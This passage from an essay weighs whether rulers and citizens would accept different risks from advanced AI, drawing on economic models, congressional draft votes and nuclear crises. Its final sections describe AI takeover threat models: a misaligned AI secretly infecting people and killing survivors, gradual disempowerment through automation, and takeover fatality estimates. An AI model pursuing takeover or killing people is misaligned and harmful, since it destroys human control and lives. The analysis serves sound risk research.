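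That conclusion depends on treating a ruler's gains as consumption. Someone who wants to rule the world, or to be remembered forever, may not tire of power as quickly as people tire of extra houses. Such a ruler would act more as the first row of the table describes, even if he was careful with his money.

Jones makes a similar point about rich and poor citizens. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth 10 times annual consumption (10 is the growth rate divided by the risk). With *γ* at 1, people starting from the average would continue for 40 years, until they were 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, they would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57 percent richer, having accepted a 4 percent chance.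 A ruler with the same risk aversion who already consumed 57 percent more than the average would therefore not want to start. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the average person wouldn't want to start either.

Jones also considers a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts AI. He calculates the cutoff with the break-even formula, replacing *u*₀ and *u*₁ with the value of all future years. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, and in some versions the death rate also halves.

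| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Growiec and Prettner make a similar calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and their cutoffs fall even faster as risk aversion rises. They assume that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year and that people discount the future by 3 percent a year. A planner acting for everyone would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to about 45 percent if risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28 percent if it is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent if it is 2.

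At higher risk aversion, their results differ from Jones's mostly because of how well off they assume people already are. In their formula, life at a bare minimum of consumption is no better than death, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. People that far above the minimum have almost nothing left to gain if their risk aversion is well above 1. If people consumed only 50 times the minimum, the cutoff at a risk aversion of 1.5 would be about 9 percent instead of 0.28 percent. The published figures are therefore a poor guide to how much risk anyone should accept, but they are better evidence that tolerance for risk falls steeply as risk aversion rises, which Jones also finds.

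If rulers are less risk-averse than citizens, the two could disagree even if they had the same exposure and expected the same gains. By Growiec and Prettner's figures, a ruler with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction on behalf of citizens who would accept only 0.28 percent. They think such a mismatch is likely because a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide, and their careers and public appearances suggest they are unusually willing to take such risks. This is an impression that hasn't been tested by measurement. People who took big risks to gain power may well be bold, but they also have more to lose once they hold it.

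### Longer lives

In Jones's results, halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9 to 29 percent when *γ* is 2. Extra wealth adds less and less to the value of a year of life in his model, but extra years don't lose value in this way. He writes that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". A one-in-four chance of dying at the start is easier to accept if someone might live for 200 years instead of 100.

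In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this much further. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

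These figures show when the gamble would lengthen the average life, but people might still not want to take it. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and that accounting for this reluctance makes waiting more attractive. He also counts only people alive today, so his calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations.

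Age could lead rulers and citizens to accept different levels of risk. By Bostrom's method, a ruler with 10 years left who hoped to gain 20 more would have a break-even risk of 67 percent, compared with 33 percent for a citizen with 40 years left who hoped for the same gain. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch, and people who are satisfied and secure to prefer a later one. Many rulers are both old and comfortable, so they have reasons to prefer either.

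The gap also depends on who gets the treatments. If everyone did, rulers and citizens would share the most valuable part of the gain, and their break-even risks would move closer together. If only the ruling circle did, Jones's figures for a *γ* of 2 suggest that its members would accept a risk of up to 29 percent, while citizens would still accept at most 4.9 percent.

Age also affects whether rulers and citizens are equally exposed to extinction. Growiec and Prettner ask how far off extinction would have to be, if it were certain, for fast growth in the meantime to be worth it. With a risk aversion of 1, the answer is about 42 years. A 70-year-old ruler would have little reason to fear dying in a catastrophe that far away, but most of today's children would still be alive when it came.

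Concern for future generations could make a ruler more or less cautious, depending on whether AI extends lives. Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a *γ* of 2, it falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too.

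### Do both sides want a safer project?

Rulers and citizens who disagree about whether to start a project may still agree about making it safer. Once the project is going ahead, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of *u*₁ to each person. That is 1.1 percent of the value of their present life for the citizen in the earlier example, and 1.5 percent for the ambitious ruler. If the safety measure has no drawbacks, both want it, and the ruler wants it more because the ruler expects to gain more from the project.

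Selfish people should be willing to pay a lot to reduce extinction risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks how much they would spend. His baseline is a 1 percent chance of extinction, of which spending could remove at most half. With a life valued at $10 million, people who cared nothing for future generations would spend 15.8 percent of national income a year for 10 years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

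Jones had to guess how well spending on safety would work. When he varied his assumptions over a wide range, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of income, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, mainly because the risk was very low or spending hardly reduced it. Doubts about whether safety research works could therefore be another reason society spends so little on it.

Safety research can also change whether a ruler starts a project. Suppose a project has a 40 percent chance of killing everyone. The ambitious ruler, whose break-even risk is 33 percent, does not start it. Then researchers publish a technique that reduces the risk to 30 percent, and he goes ahead. His citizens, who would accept only 9 percent, now face a 30 percent chance of death from a project that had posed no risk to them while it was not being pursued. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a simple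 model of agi deployment risk*, calls this risk compensation. It means that rulers and citizens can disagree about whether a partial improvement is good news, but it does not make safety research a mistake, since the ruler might have gone ahead anyway.

### When safety costs time

Agreement becomes harder when making AI safer means waiting. In the Forum post's model, the danger of launching falls by a fraction *k* each year, while anyone who waits has an annual chance *m* of dying from something else. A person who cares only about surviving to see a successful launch should wait until the danger falls to *m* / (*m* + *k*).

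Suppose *k* is 10 percent. A young citizen with a 0.2 percent chance of dying each year would wait until the launch risk fell to 2 percent. An elderly ruler with a 3 percent chance of dying each year would launch at 23 percent. Both want AI to be safe, but the ruler has less time left to benefit from it.

A ruler may also worry that someone else will be in office when the benefits arrive. Suppose success is worth 15 to the ambitious ruler if he is in power and 11, the same as to a citizen, if he is not. Launching now carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and waiting a few years would reduce it to 10 percent.

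If the ruler launches now, he can expect 0.8 × 15 = 12. If he is sure to stay in office, waiting is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, so he waits. But if he has an even chance of losing office during the delay, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 13 = 11.7, so he launches. A citizen who could not stop the project would prefer to wait in either case, because 0.9 × 11 is more than 0.8 × 11. So although Kant would have trusted an elected president more than a dictator, a president facing a close election could be in more of a hurry than a dictator who expects to rule for decades.

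Bostrom's models give some reason to think the disagreement would often be over a fairly short delay. For many combinations of risk and safety progress, the best policy for people alive today is to wait months or a few years once the AI is ready. Researchers could use that time to study the actual system, and they would probably learn fast at first. Longer delays make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and falls slowly.

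### When safety costs the lead

Waiting may also let a rival win, but this need not lead to a race in the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Two countries each choose between racing and a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* is the advantage of coming first. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, in which case both sides lose *C*.

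Suppose the countries have equal chances if both hold back, and one that races alone has a 90 percent chance of winning. If *C* is 1, racing alone is better than holding back only when *W* is above about 0.68. A ruler who would lose 90 percent of what he values by coming second would race, while a citizen who would lose 30 percent would prefer the moratorium. If *C* is 2, neither would race, however much the ruler wanted to win. A large enough shared loss can therefore lead rulers and citizens to the same choice even when their gains are very unequal, at least if their rival is also holding back.

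Companies face a version of the same problem, although they mostly compete for money. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI companies that would all lose their stakes in a catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that is best for all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Removing the contest for the prize would alone close more than nine-tenths of the gap in risk in Gan's main case, and 69 percent of it if the risk at full speed is 25 percent.

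Gan counts what each company would lose, but not what its leader would lose by dying, so the model may overestimate how fast leaders who fear death would develop AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that shared danger does not rule out racing. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, both firms can still end up racing at full speed.

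On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. In the model, making every company use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, up from 5 percent, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The companies could reduce it to 4 percent by agreeing to slow down.

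## Evidence that personal exposure changes leaders' decisions

The shared-exposure argument works only if leaders decide differently when a disaster would hurt them too. This is hard to test because leaders who face danger in a war usually differ from safer leaders in other ways, such as their politics or the countries they govern. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, found an unusually good test in the US Congress, where chance decided which members had a child the army could draft.

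### Sons, daughters and the draft

Kant's complaint came up in Congress in April 1917, when the House of Representatives was debating conscription for the First World War. Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed an amendment to make members of Congress subject to the draft. Frank Clark of Florida agreed, saying it would be cowardly to declare war and send young boys to fight "while our precious hides are exempt". The amendment failed by 130 votes to 86, as McGuirk and colleagues recount.

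Members of Congress did not face the draft themselves, but their sons did. Only men could be drafted, so a legislator with a 22-year-old son had more to lose from conscription than one with a 22-year-old daughter. A child's sex is a matter of chance, so these two groups of legislators should otherwise have voted alike. McGuirk, an economist, told Tufts Now, his university's news site, that the comparison was "like we were doing a clinical trial".

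The researchers identified 248 votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, covering the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They read newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favored the draft, which was not always obvious. For example, isolationists supported a 1917 proposal to conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill would have drafted men without asking for volunteers first. The researchers could classify 140 votes. They analyzed 37 of these separately because those votes were on changing the age limits, which left 103 for the main comparison.

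Legislators with a draft-age son voted for conscription 56 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for those with a draft-age daughter and no draft-age son. After adjusting for how many sons and children each legislator had, McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a draft-age son reduced support by 7 to 11 percentage points. This is nearly as large as the effect of belonging to the president's party, which raised support by about 11 points. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain. With the fullest set of adjustments, the main comparison gives 7.6 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 15.

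The researchers also made several other comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in support for conscription |
|---|---|
| Same legislator over time, as children enter and leave draft age | 6 to 11 points lower with a draft-age son than with a draft-age daughter |
| Legislators whose only son is just over the upper age limit, against those whose only son is just under it | 19 points higher |
| The same comparison for an only daughter | None |
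| Same legislator, a year after the youngest son passes the age limit, against a year before | About 12.5 points higher |
| Votes that had nothing to do with the draft, son against daughter | No clear difference |

Legislators' support for conscription recovered quickly after their sons passed the age limit, which suggests that they were mostly protecting their own families. If having a son at risk had taught them more about what war does to soldiers and their families, and so led them to oppose conscription for everyone's sake, their opposition would probably have lasted after the son was too old to be drafted. In a 2021 draft paper, McGuirk and colleagues thought that such information also played some part, because the change at the age limit was smaller when they followed the same legislator over time.

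To avoid relying on their own reading of the votes, the researchers also identified well-known hawks and doves in each Congress and counted a vote as hawkish if it sided with the hawks against the doves. The main result held, with a draft-age son again reducing support on draft-related votes by roughly 7 to 11 points. The two groups of legislators being compared were also similar in party, age, income and time in office.

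The comparison may understate the effect, because legislators with daughters could worry about their sons-in-law. Legislators with only daughters supported conscription in 61 percent of votes when a daughter was of draft age, and in 67 percent of votes when no daughter was.

McGuirk and colleagues calculate that if every member of Congress had had a draft-age son, 30 of the 88 votes that favored conscription would have gone against it. By their estimate, the Senate would have voted to end the draft in 1970 and to withdraw from Southeast Asia in 1971, two years before the Paris peace agreement. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the same proposals would have come up in the same form.

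Earlier versions of the study, from 2017 to 2021, gave different figures, with support falling by 10 to 17 percent of its average level. Average support in the 2021 version was 60.5 percent, so the fall was about 6 to 10 percentage points. That version also included legislators with no draft-age child, whom the published comparison leaves out.

The estimate of the recovery changed more, because McGuirk and colleagues changed their method. Their 2020 estimate was about a quarter of average support and their 2021 estimate was a fifth, both based on following individual legislators over time. The published estimate of 19 points, about a third of average support, comes from comparing different legislators who each had one son.

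### From the draft to extinction

The draft votes are only a partial guide to how a ruler would treat a risk of extinction. Most of them decided how many soldiers to send to a war that had already begun. The people at risk were also the legislators' sons rather than the legislators themselves, and some parents would sooner risk their own lives than a child's. The study therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to leaders' concern for their children more directly than their appeal to leaders' concern for themselves.

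The danger was also easy to see. A legislator knew his son's age and the bill's age limits, and he could read about the casualties in the newspaper. A ruler's advisers might tell him that AI could turn out to be harmless, but nobody told the legislator that about war.

McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man registered for the draft had about a 0.2 percent chance of dying in battle, although he could also come home injured or lose years of his career. If legislators changed their votes over a danger this small, a ruler who believed that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing his children would have far more reason to act.

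Legislators' sons also had ways to avoid combat that nobody would have in an extinction. During the Vietnam War, a young man with connections might get a deferment or join the National Guard. McGuirk and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a quarter of the eligible men who later became judges or members of Congress served, as draftees or as volunteers motivated by the draft. Without these options, the effect on legislators might have been larger.

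A legislator's vote is hard to compare with a ruler's decision. One vote among hundreds rarely settles the outcome, so a legislator who votes against conscription does little to protect his son. He may vote that way because he could not bear to vote for it. A ruler who can stop a project has more reason to weigh the danger carefully, but would also give up more by stopping it.

Exposure did not always bring legislators closer to their voters. Conscription seems to have been popular during the First World War, and legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election then. A 2017 draft by McGuirk and colleagues reported that such legislators were generally more likely to win, but the published version finds no clear advantage even during the Cold War, when conscription was unpopular. Legislators with sons at risk shared that worry only with other parents of sons, who were just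 some of the voters. Extinction would threaten every voter, so a ruler who fears it should be at odds with fewer of them.

### Royal cousins, murdered kings and infected presidents

Evidence about other leaders is more mixed. In *A Network of Thrones*, Benzell and Cooke (2021) studied family ties between European monarchs from 1495 to 1918. When a relative shared by two rulers died of causes unrelated to politics, wars between them became substantially more frequent and lasted longer. The share of monarchs with such ties tripled over the period, which may help explain why European wars became rarer.

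A king might hesitate to attack a cousin out of affection, or because relatives could settle a quarrel. Family ties may also have encouraged trade and the spread of culture, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. None of this requires the king to fear for his own life. The ties also weren't enough to stop the First World War, in which Britain's George V and Germany's Wilhelm II were first cousins.

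Many monarchs had reason to fear for their lives. Manuel Eisner, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge, studied the deaths of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800 and found that 22 percent died violently. Fifteen percent were murdered, and the remaining 7 percent died in accidents, battles and other killings. Kant was wrong if he thought kings led safe lives, but he had a point about war, because most of the violent deaths were murders, and staying out of foreign wars would not have protected a king from rivals at court.

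Past danger may affect leaders differently from future danger. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam (2014) found that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start conflicts, while those who had seen combat were less likely to do so. This fits the idea that people who know what war is like are more careful about starting one, but people who choose to join an army may also differ from those who don't.

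Covid-19 exposed leaders to the same disease as everyone else. PsyPost's *Congress members less outspoken against COVID-19 policies after personal infections* describes a study that used an AI language model to classify tweets and press releases by members of the US Congress. In the weeks after being infected, members posted about 30 percent fewer messages opposing measures such as mask mandates. The study measured public statements, which are easier to change than votes.

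Think Global Health reported that many national leaders who had played down COVID-19, including Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil and Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, kept much the same behavior and message after falling ill. According to TIME, Bolsonaro's infection "turbocharged" his approach, and he boasted of taking hydroxychloroquine, an unproven treatment. A leader who recovers may conclude that he was right not to worry. No one would recover from extinction, but a ruler who had come through several smaller AI accidents might draw the same conclusion.

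Even a leader with a child at war may support the war. Senator Tim Johnson of South Dakota voted in October 2002 to authorize force against Iraq. By March 2003 his son, an army sergeant, was stationed in Kuwait. Roll Call's *As Johnson Sends Son to War, Other Members Wait for Call* (2003) reported that Johnson seemed to be the only member of Congress with a child on the front line. Mao Zedong's eldest son died in an American air strike in Korea in November 1950, and China fought on until 1953. Both cases are consistent with the findings about the draft, since a difference of 7 to 11 points still leaves many exposed legislators voting for conscription.

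### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962

Nuclear weapons are the closest thing to a real test of how shared exposure to destruction affects leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could each expect a full-scale war to destroy his capital and quite possibly kill him and his family.

After American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. He later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that he had thought the odds of war were "somewhere between one out of three and even". His own exposure did not stop him from taking what he thought was an enormous risk, but it may have made him more willing to compromise. On October 27 he argued for trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones, although most of his advisers objected. The crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return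 for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they had been afraid, but mainly for other people. In *Thirteen Days* (1969), his memoir of the crisis, Robert Kennedy wrote that the thought that disturbed his brother most was the death of children everywhere, who had no say in the confrontation. Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had been frightened of what could happen to his country and to others. Khrushchev, whose son Leonid, a pilot, had died in the Second World War, also wrote to Kennedy on October 26 that he had lived through two wars and had seen them spread death through cities and villages.

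These statements may not fully explain their motives, since a leader terrified of dying would probably still prefer to talk about the children. But we have no document showing that either man chose peace to save his own life.

The disagreements among Kennedy's and Khrushchev's advisers and allies are more informative. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, pressed Kennedy to bomb Cuba and compared the blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. LeMay worked in Washington and would have been in as much danger as Kennedy. Fidel Castro was in more danger than either, yet he urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. Sharing the danger did not lead these men to the same choice, partly because they disagreed about what the other side would do.

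### Reagan and Gorbachev

On October 10, 1983, Ronald Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to keep a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war.

In the same autumn, Reagan received a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which he called a sobering experience. He wrote in his memoirs that the events it described resembled those in the film, and that he thought the people at the Pentagon who still believed such a war was winnable were crazy. In his diary entry for November 18, he also wrote that he believed Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that the United States should assure them it planned none. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet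 Union.

The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the film, the briefing and a tense NATO exercise called Able Archer helped change Reagan's policy. But Reagan had already stated his main conclusion, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, in a radio address in April 1982. Jack Matlock, who advised him on Soviet affairs, has said that work on a more conciliatory policy began before the autumn of 1983. The film may have made Reagan feel the danger more strongly without changing what he believed about it.

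Reagan wrote in his memoirs that surviving an assassination attempt in 1981 had perhaps made him feel he should use his remaining years to reduce the threat of nuclear war. But he described this as a duty to God, and the shooting had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. The episode shows how hard it is to separate fear of death from other motives, even for a leader who wrote about both.

When Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, they issued a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither side would seek military superiority. Signing it did not require either country to give up weapons, and together they kept more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. The statement became more convincing in 1987, when the two men signed a treaty to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500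 kilometers.

### Mao's view of survival

Mao seemed much less afraid. Speaking to Communist leaders in Moscow in November 1957, he said a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or perhaps half. Even if half died, he said, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and in a few years there would be 2.7 billion people again.

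Taken literally, Mao's remark means he would accept enormous losses for an expected large gain. This does not contradict the shared-exposure argument, because he was talking about a war that half of humanity would survive. He may also have been bluffing. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, and a leader who can't retaliate has good reason to persuade stronger enemies that he doesn't fear them. In the same speech, Mao said that China was still building its economy and wanted peace.

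Mao had spoken calmly about half of humanity dying, but he moved away from the danger when he thought China might be bombed. In 1969, after deadly clashes on the Soviet border, Chinese leaders came to fear a surprise attack, possibly a nuclear one. In October Mao left Beijing for Wuhan, about 1,000 kilometers to the south, and other leaders scattered to different cities. China also opened talks with the Soviet Union that month. We can't tell whether fear for himself made Mao willing to negotiate, since the far greater danger to China as a whole was also a reason to do so.

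### Other reasons for nuclear peace

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Leaders' fear for their own lives is only one possible reason.

A simpler explanation for leaders' restraint is that they feared for their countries. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would regard a single hydrogen bomb on one of his cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as a disaster beyond history. A leader could think so because he cared about his people or because he wanted to keep a country to govern. Either motive would restrain him even if he expected to survive in a shelter.

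In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues instead that leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as morally unacceptable. She points out that the United States did not use them in Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so fear for his own life can hardly explain President George H. W. Bush's restraint. But he also had practical reasons, since American forces were winning without nuclear weapons and using them would have outraged his allies.

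The public may not feel this taboo very strongly. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would save 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of the strike, even when told it would kill two million Iranian civilians. Citizens who expect no retaliation can be as careless with foreigners' lives as Kant's king was with his subjects'. A leader's restraint would then have to come from something other than shared danger, and might go further than his citizens wanted.

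Luck also played a part. Fear might make a head of government more careful, but he can't guard against dangers he doesn't know about. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, came to believe that luck had prevented nuclear war in 1962. At the time he did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. American sailors were dropping small explosives to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some Soviet accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it, although historians disagree about how close he came to firing. In September 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

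The long peace is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in each of those years, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding one. At 3 percent a year, it would have had about a 10 percent chance. The absence of nuclear war therefore isn't enough to show that leaders' fears kept the risk very low.

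McGuirk and colleagues could isolate the effect of personal exposure because chance determined whether otherwise similar legislators had sons or daughters. No such comparison exists for nuclear war, because a crisis that endangered Kennedy also endangered his family and his country, and each danger gave him a reason to avoid war. Extinction would also threaten a ruler, his family and his country together, so if he cares about his people, it may not matter whether he acts out of fear for himself or for them.

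The effect of personal exposure matters for a ruler who cares mainly about himself. The nuclear-armed rulers who seem to have valued their citizens' lives least, such as Mao and the Kims of North Korea, have had small arsenals and much stronger enemies, so their restraint could come from fear of death or from having no chance of winning.

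## AI catastrophes that some people would survive

Mao could speak calmly about nuclear war because he expected half of humanity to survive it. Many AI disasters would also leave survivors. A partial loss is a catastrophe that kills or disempowers many people but leaves some alive or in power. It can hurt rulers much less than citizens, and some kinds would make a ruler more powerful. In each case, it matters who dies, who loses power and who still has a good life afterwards.

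The table below is an original comparison of seven outcomes. Its entries are rough judgments, not published estimates.

| Outcome | Citizen's likely loss | Ruler's likely loss | Who loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Life | Life | Neither |
| AI-assisted pandemic with survivors | A high risk of death | A lower risk of death, and perhaps office | Citizen |
| Limited nuclear war | Life near the targets, mostly money and security elsewhere | Probably office at most | Citizen |
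| General nuclear war | A high risk of death from blast or hunger | A high risk of death in the first hours, less risk of hunger, and perhaps no state left to rule | Usually the citizen |
| AI takeover with survivors | Possibly life, and any say in the future | Possibly life, and all power | Unclear |
| Gradual disempowerment | Political influence, then perhaps a decent living | Nothing at first, then control | Citizen at first |
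| A small group ruling through obedient AI | Political power, and possibly everything else | Nothing for a ruler in the group, power or life for one outside it | Citizen, unless the ruler is outside the group |

### Pandemics and nuclear wars

AI could help someone design a pathogen far deadlier than any natural one. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a small team that looked for ways AI could kill everyone. He writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger.

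A ruler is well placed to survive a disease outbreak. He would probably hear about it early, could avoid other people and would be near the front of the line for a vaccine. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, but Alfonso XI of Castile was one of very few reigning monarchs who died of it.

This advantage would shrink if the disease spread unnoticed. In the scenario AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project, a misaligned AI silently infects almost everyone and then triggers the infection with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that the plan would work so reliably if the defenders also had very powerful AI.

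An AI race could also lead to nuclear war without any AI being misaligned. A state about to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could, because it could not trust the winner to leave it alone. New weapons might also let one side destroy the other's missiles on the ground, which would give both sides a reason to strike first.

In a limited war, with a few strikes on data centers or military bases, most of the dead would be people near the targets. A ruler in a distant capital would probably survive, although the public might remove him from power afterwards. In the first hours of a general war, he would be in more danger than a farmer, because capitals and command posts would be early targets, but he would have warning and protection that the farmer lacked.

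After a nuclear war, hunger would kill far more people than the explosions. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests. More than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, they estimated, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. A government that controlled the remaining food would probably feed itself first. Vermeer thinks that even a war using all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would probably leave some people alive, so a ruler could hope to survive.

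### Gradual disempowerment

An AI catastrophe could happen gradually, without sudden violence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies through many small decisions to replace humans with AI. They start from the observation that a government serves its people partly because it needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need has given even dictators a reason to educate their people and to avoid provoking them too far.

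Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could remove these reasons:

1. Companies and governments use AI in place of workers and officials because it is cheaper and faster. Those that refuse fall behind their rivals.
2. People earn less from work, and more of the state's revenue comes from taxes on AI profits. The state then has less reason to invest in its citizens' skills.
3. AI takes over much of the work of the police and the army. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces would remove that check. Better surveillance also lets the government stop protests before they grow.
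4. AI drafts and interprets laws, which become too complicated for citizens to understand or challenge.
5. Elections continue, but ignoring the voters now costs the government very little.

Giving citizens money would not fully solve the problem, because a state that supported them would have power over them and need nothing from them. They might stay comfortable and lose only their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. That could end in the extinction of everyone, including rulers.

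Some of the evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than taxes. Their governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when drillers found a major oil field off its coast in 1969, and it has remained one. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits despite collecting little tax from them. So citizens who lose their economic leverage may still live well, at least if they have strong institutions or a government that wants their loyalty. These cases don't show what would happen if a state did not need people at all, because every oil state still depends on human soldiers and officials.

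Rulers would gain from the early stages. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power when his army stopped defending him, and a firing squad shot him three days later. A dictator with automated forces would have much less to fear from disloyal soldiers. He would also depend less on taxpayers, so he could keep more of the country's wealth for himself and his allies.

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect rulers to stay in control indefinitely. Politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean, until the important decisions were "disconnected from citizens and even politicians". If a ruler tried to take back control, his country might be unable to compete while relying on people instead of AI. Rulers and citizens would then share the loss of control, but the rulers might have had decades of greater power first.

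### A small group with obedient AI

Citizens could lose their power even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. If a ruler and a few allies controlled the only superintelligence, they would not need anyone else's labor or consent. They might give everyone a comfortable life, but nobody could force them to.

Fear of extinction would not discourage a ruler from seeking an AI that obeys only him, even if it led him to fund safety research. He and his citizens might therefore agree on measures against extinction but disagree about who should give the AI its orders.

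The small group might instead be the heads of an AI company. A ruler would then have the same reason as his citizens to stop them, and perhaps a stronger one, since he would be among the first people they needed to remove from power.

### How many people would an AI takeover kill?

Researchers disagree about how deadly a takeover by misaligned AI would be. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that it would kill about half of all people on average and have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction. He calls the subject very speculative. He also counts people as dead if an AI turns them into very different people without their consent.

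His estimate combines three causes:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes the Earth unlivable | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill or transform people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% of people on average, if industrial growth has not caused extinction | 5% |

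AI systems that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or destroy the living things that people depend on. But Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for the systems to spare them.

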